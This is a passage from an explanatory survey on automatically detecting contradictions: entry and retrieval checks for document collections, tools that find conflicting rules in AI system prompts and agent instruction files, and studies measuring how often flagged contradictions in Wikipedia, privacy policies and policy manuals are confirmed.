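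To measure the effect on answers, the researchers created 100 documents and an altered copy of each, with some names or other details replaced. They then asked 500 questions, 200 of which concerned an altered passage. For those 200 questions, an altered passage reached the model 85% of the time without the entry check and 18% with it.

The answers improved much less. On the affected questions, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 63.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Accuracy was only 66.5% when the collection contained no altered documents, so there was little room for improvement. The share of answers that repeated an altered detail fell from 3.5% to 0.5%. It was low to begin with, perhaps because many of the altered details were implausible. More plausible errors might do more damage and make the check more valuable. But the test's simulated reviewer settled every real conflict correctly,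 so people would probably achieve a smaller reduction than the one from 85% to 18%.

The entry check would also miss more contradictions between passages written by different people. On *WikiContradict*, the similarity search discarded 15.8% of the contradictory pairs before they reached the judge. The search and judge together would have caught 59.5%. When the judge made errors on the altered documents, it typically identified the different names or numbers in two nearly identical passages but classified the difference as unimportant.

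An entry check can also become incomplete as a collection grows. *WorldDB* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, therefore periodically searches its stored facts for contradictions between items that it never compared on entry. It flags any item with two values for a relation that should have only one, such as a person with two dates of birth. A retrieval check can also catch conflicts missed on entry and remind users of disagreements that a reviewer chose to keep.

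### Contradictions in system prompts

System prompts are worth checking for conflicts early because one prompt may govern many conversations and developers can correct it before release. *Arbiter*, from March 2026, labels each of the 56 blocks in Claude Code's system prompt by the topic or tool it covers and by whether it is a requirement, a prohibition, advice or information. Its five rules define the problems to look for: a requirement that clashes with a prohibition, overlapping instructions, unclear priorities, unstated dependencies and repeated text.

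Applying all five rules to every combination of blocks would take 56 × 56 × 5 = 15,680 checks, or 7,700 counting each pair of different blocks only once. The labels reduce the number to between 100 and 200, because most rules apply only to certain combinations. For example, a search for direct contradictions can skip two blocks about unrelated tools or two blocks that both require something.

This method easily finds the contradiction described earlier, in which the model must always use a to-do list tool and must never use it. The labels show that the blocks cover the same tool and that one requires what the others forbid. Mason estimates that a program without a language model could find 20 of the 21 problems he lists. In the exception, a planning mode restricts the file-editing tools, while a general rule forbids editing files through the command line. Neither rule mentions the other,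 but together they can leave the model with no permitted way to edit a file.

Filtering by topic could miss conflicts between rules that seem unrelated, such as the one in *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* that appeared only as a type error when the code ran. To find problems outside the five rules, Mason had ten models read the prompt in turn and report anything interesting. They produced 116 findings for about $0.24. In Google's Gemini CLI, the same method found that a rule to explain every tool call in a sentence conflicts with a rule to keep output under three lines, but only when a task needs several tool calls.

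*Arbiter* shows that a search is cheap, but not how accurate it is. It uses the same 21 problems as both its result and its reference labels, and no second person labelled them independently. In a correction from October 2026, Mason says he did not record a verdict on each of the models' findings, so their precision is unknown.

OpenAI's *Optimize Prompts*, a guide to building a tool that improves prompts, has a similar weakness. Its contradiction checker is GPT-4.1, instructed to compare every requirement and prohibition with all the others and list at most five contradictions. Together with checkers for other problems, it labelled all 20 test examples correctly. But OpenAI had used the same 20 examples to choose the model and refine the instructions.

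### False alarms in real documents

Four studies looked for contradictions that nobody had planted and then had people check what the models found.

| Study | Material | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| dos Santos and colleagues | 100 instruction files for coding agents | 28 | 16 (57%) |
| Semnani and colleagues | 700 facts from Wikipedia | 44 | 23 (52%) |
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* | 10 privacy policies | 19 | 5 (26%) |
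| *CLASH* | 27 volumes of US defence personnel policy | 30 | 2 (7%) |

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, come closest to supplying the figure that *Arbiter* lacks. They used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to examine files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. One file told the agent to put new components in two different folders. A single researcher reviewed the flagged conflicts, and the study does not report how many conflicts the model missed.

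*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) shows why precision is so much lower on Wikipedia than in tests with planted conflicts. The paper's system searched Wikipedia for evidence against each fact and wrongly flagged 21 of the 677 facts without a confirmed contradiction, or about 3%. Because real contradictions were also rare, those 21 errors made up nearly half of its warnings.

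The privacy-policy figure, from *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026), is the best result from several models and prompts. Two older programs designed for the task found no real contradictions in the same policies. In *CLASH*, four models voted on the 30 candidates, and a person then checked those that remained. The same procedure found three contradictions in a university's rules. In one of them, two policies required different forms for reporting discrimination.

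A tool with this many false alarms can still save people time. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies per hour with Semnani and colleagues' system than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. The researchers had picked articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the benefit would probably be smaller on ordinary articles.
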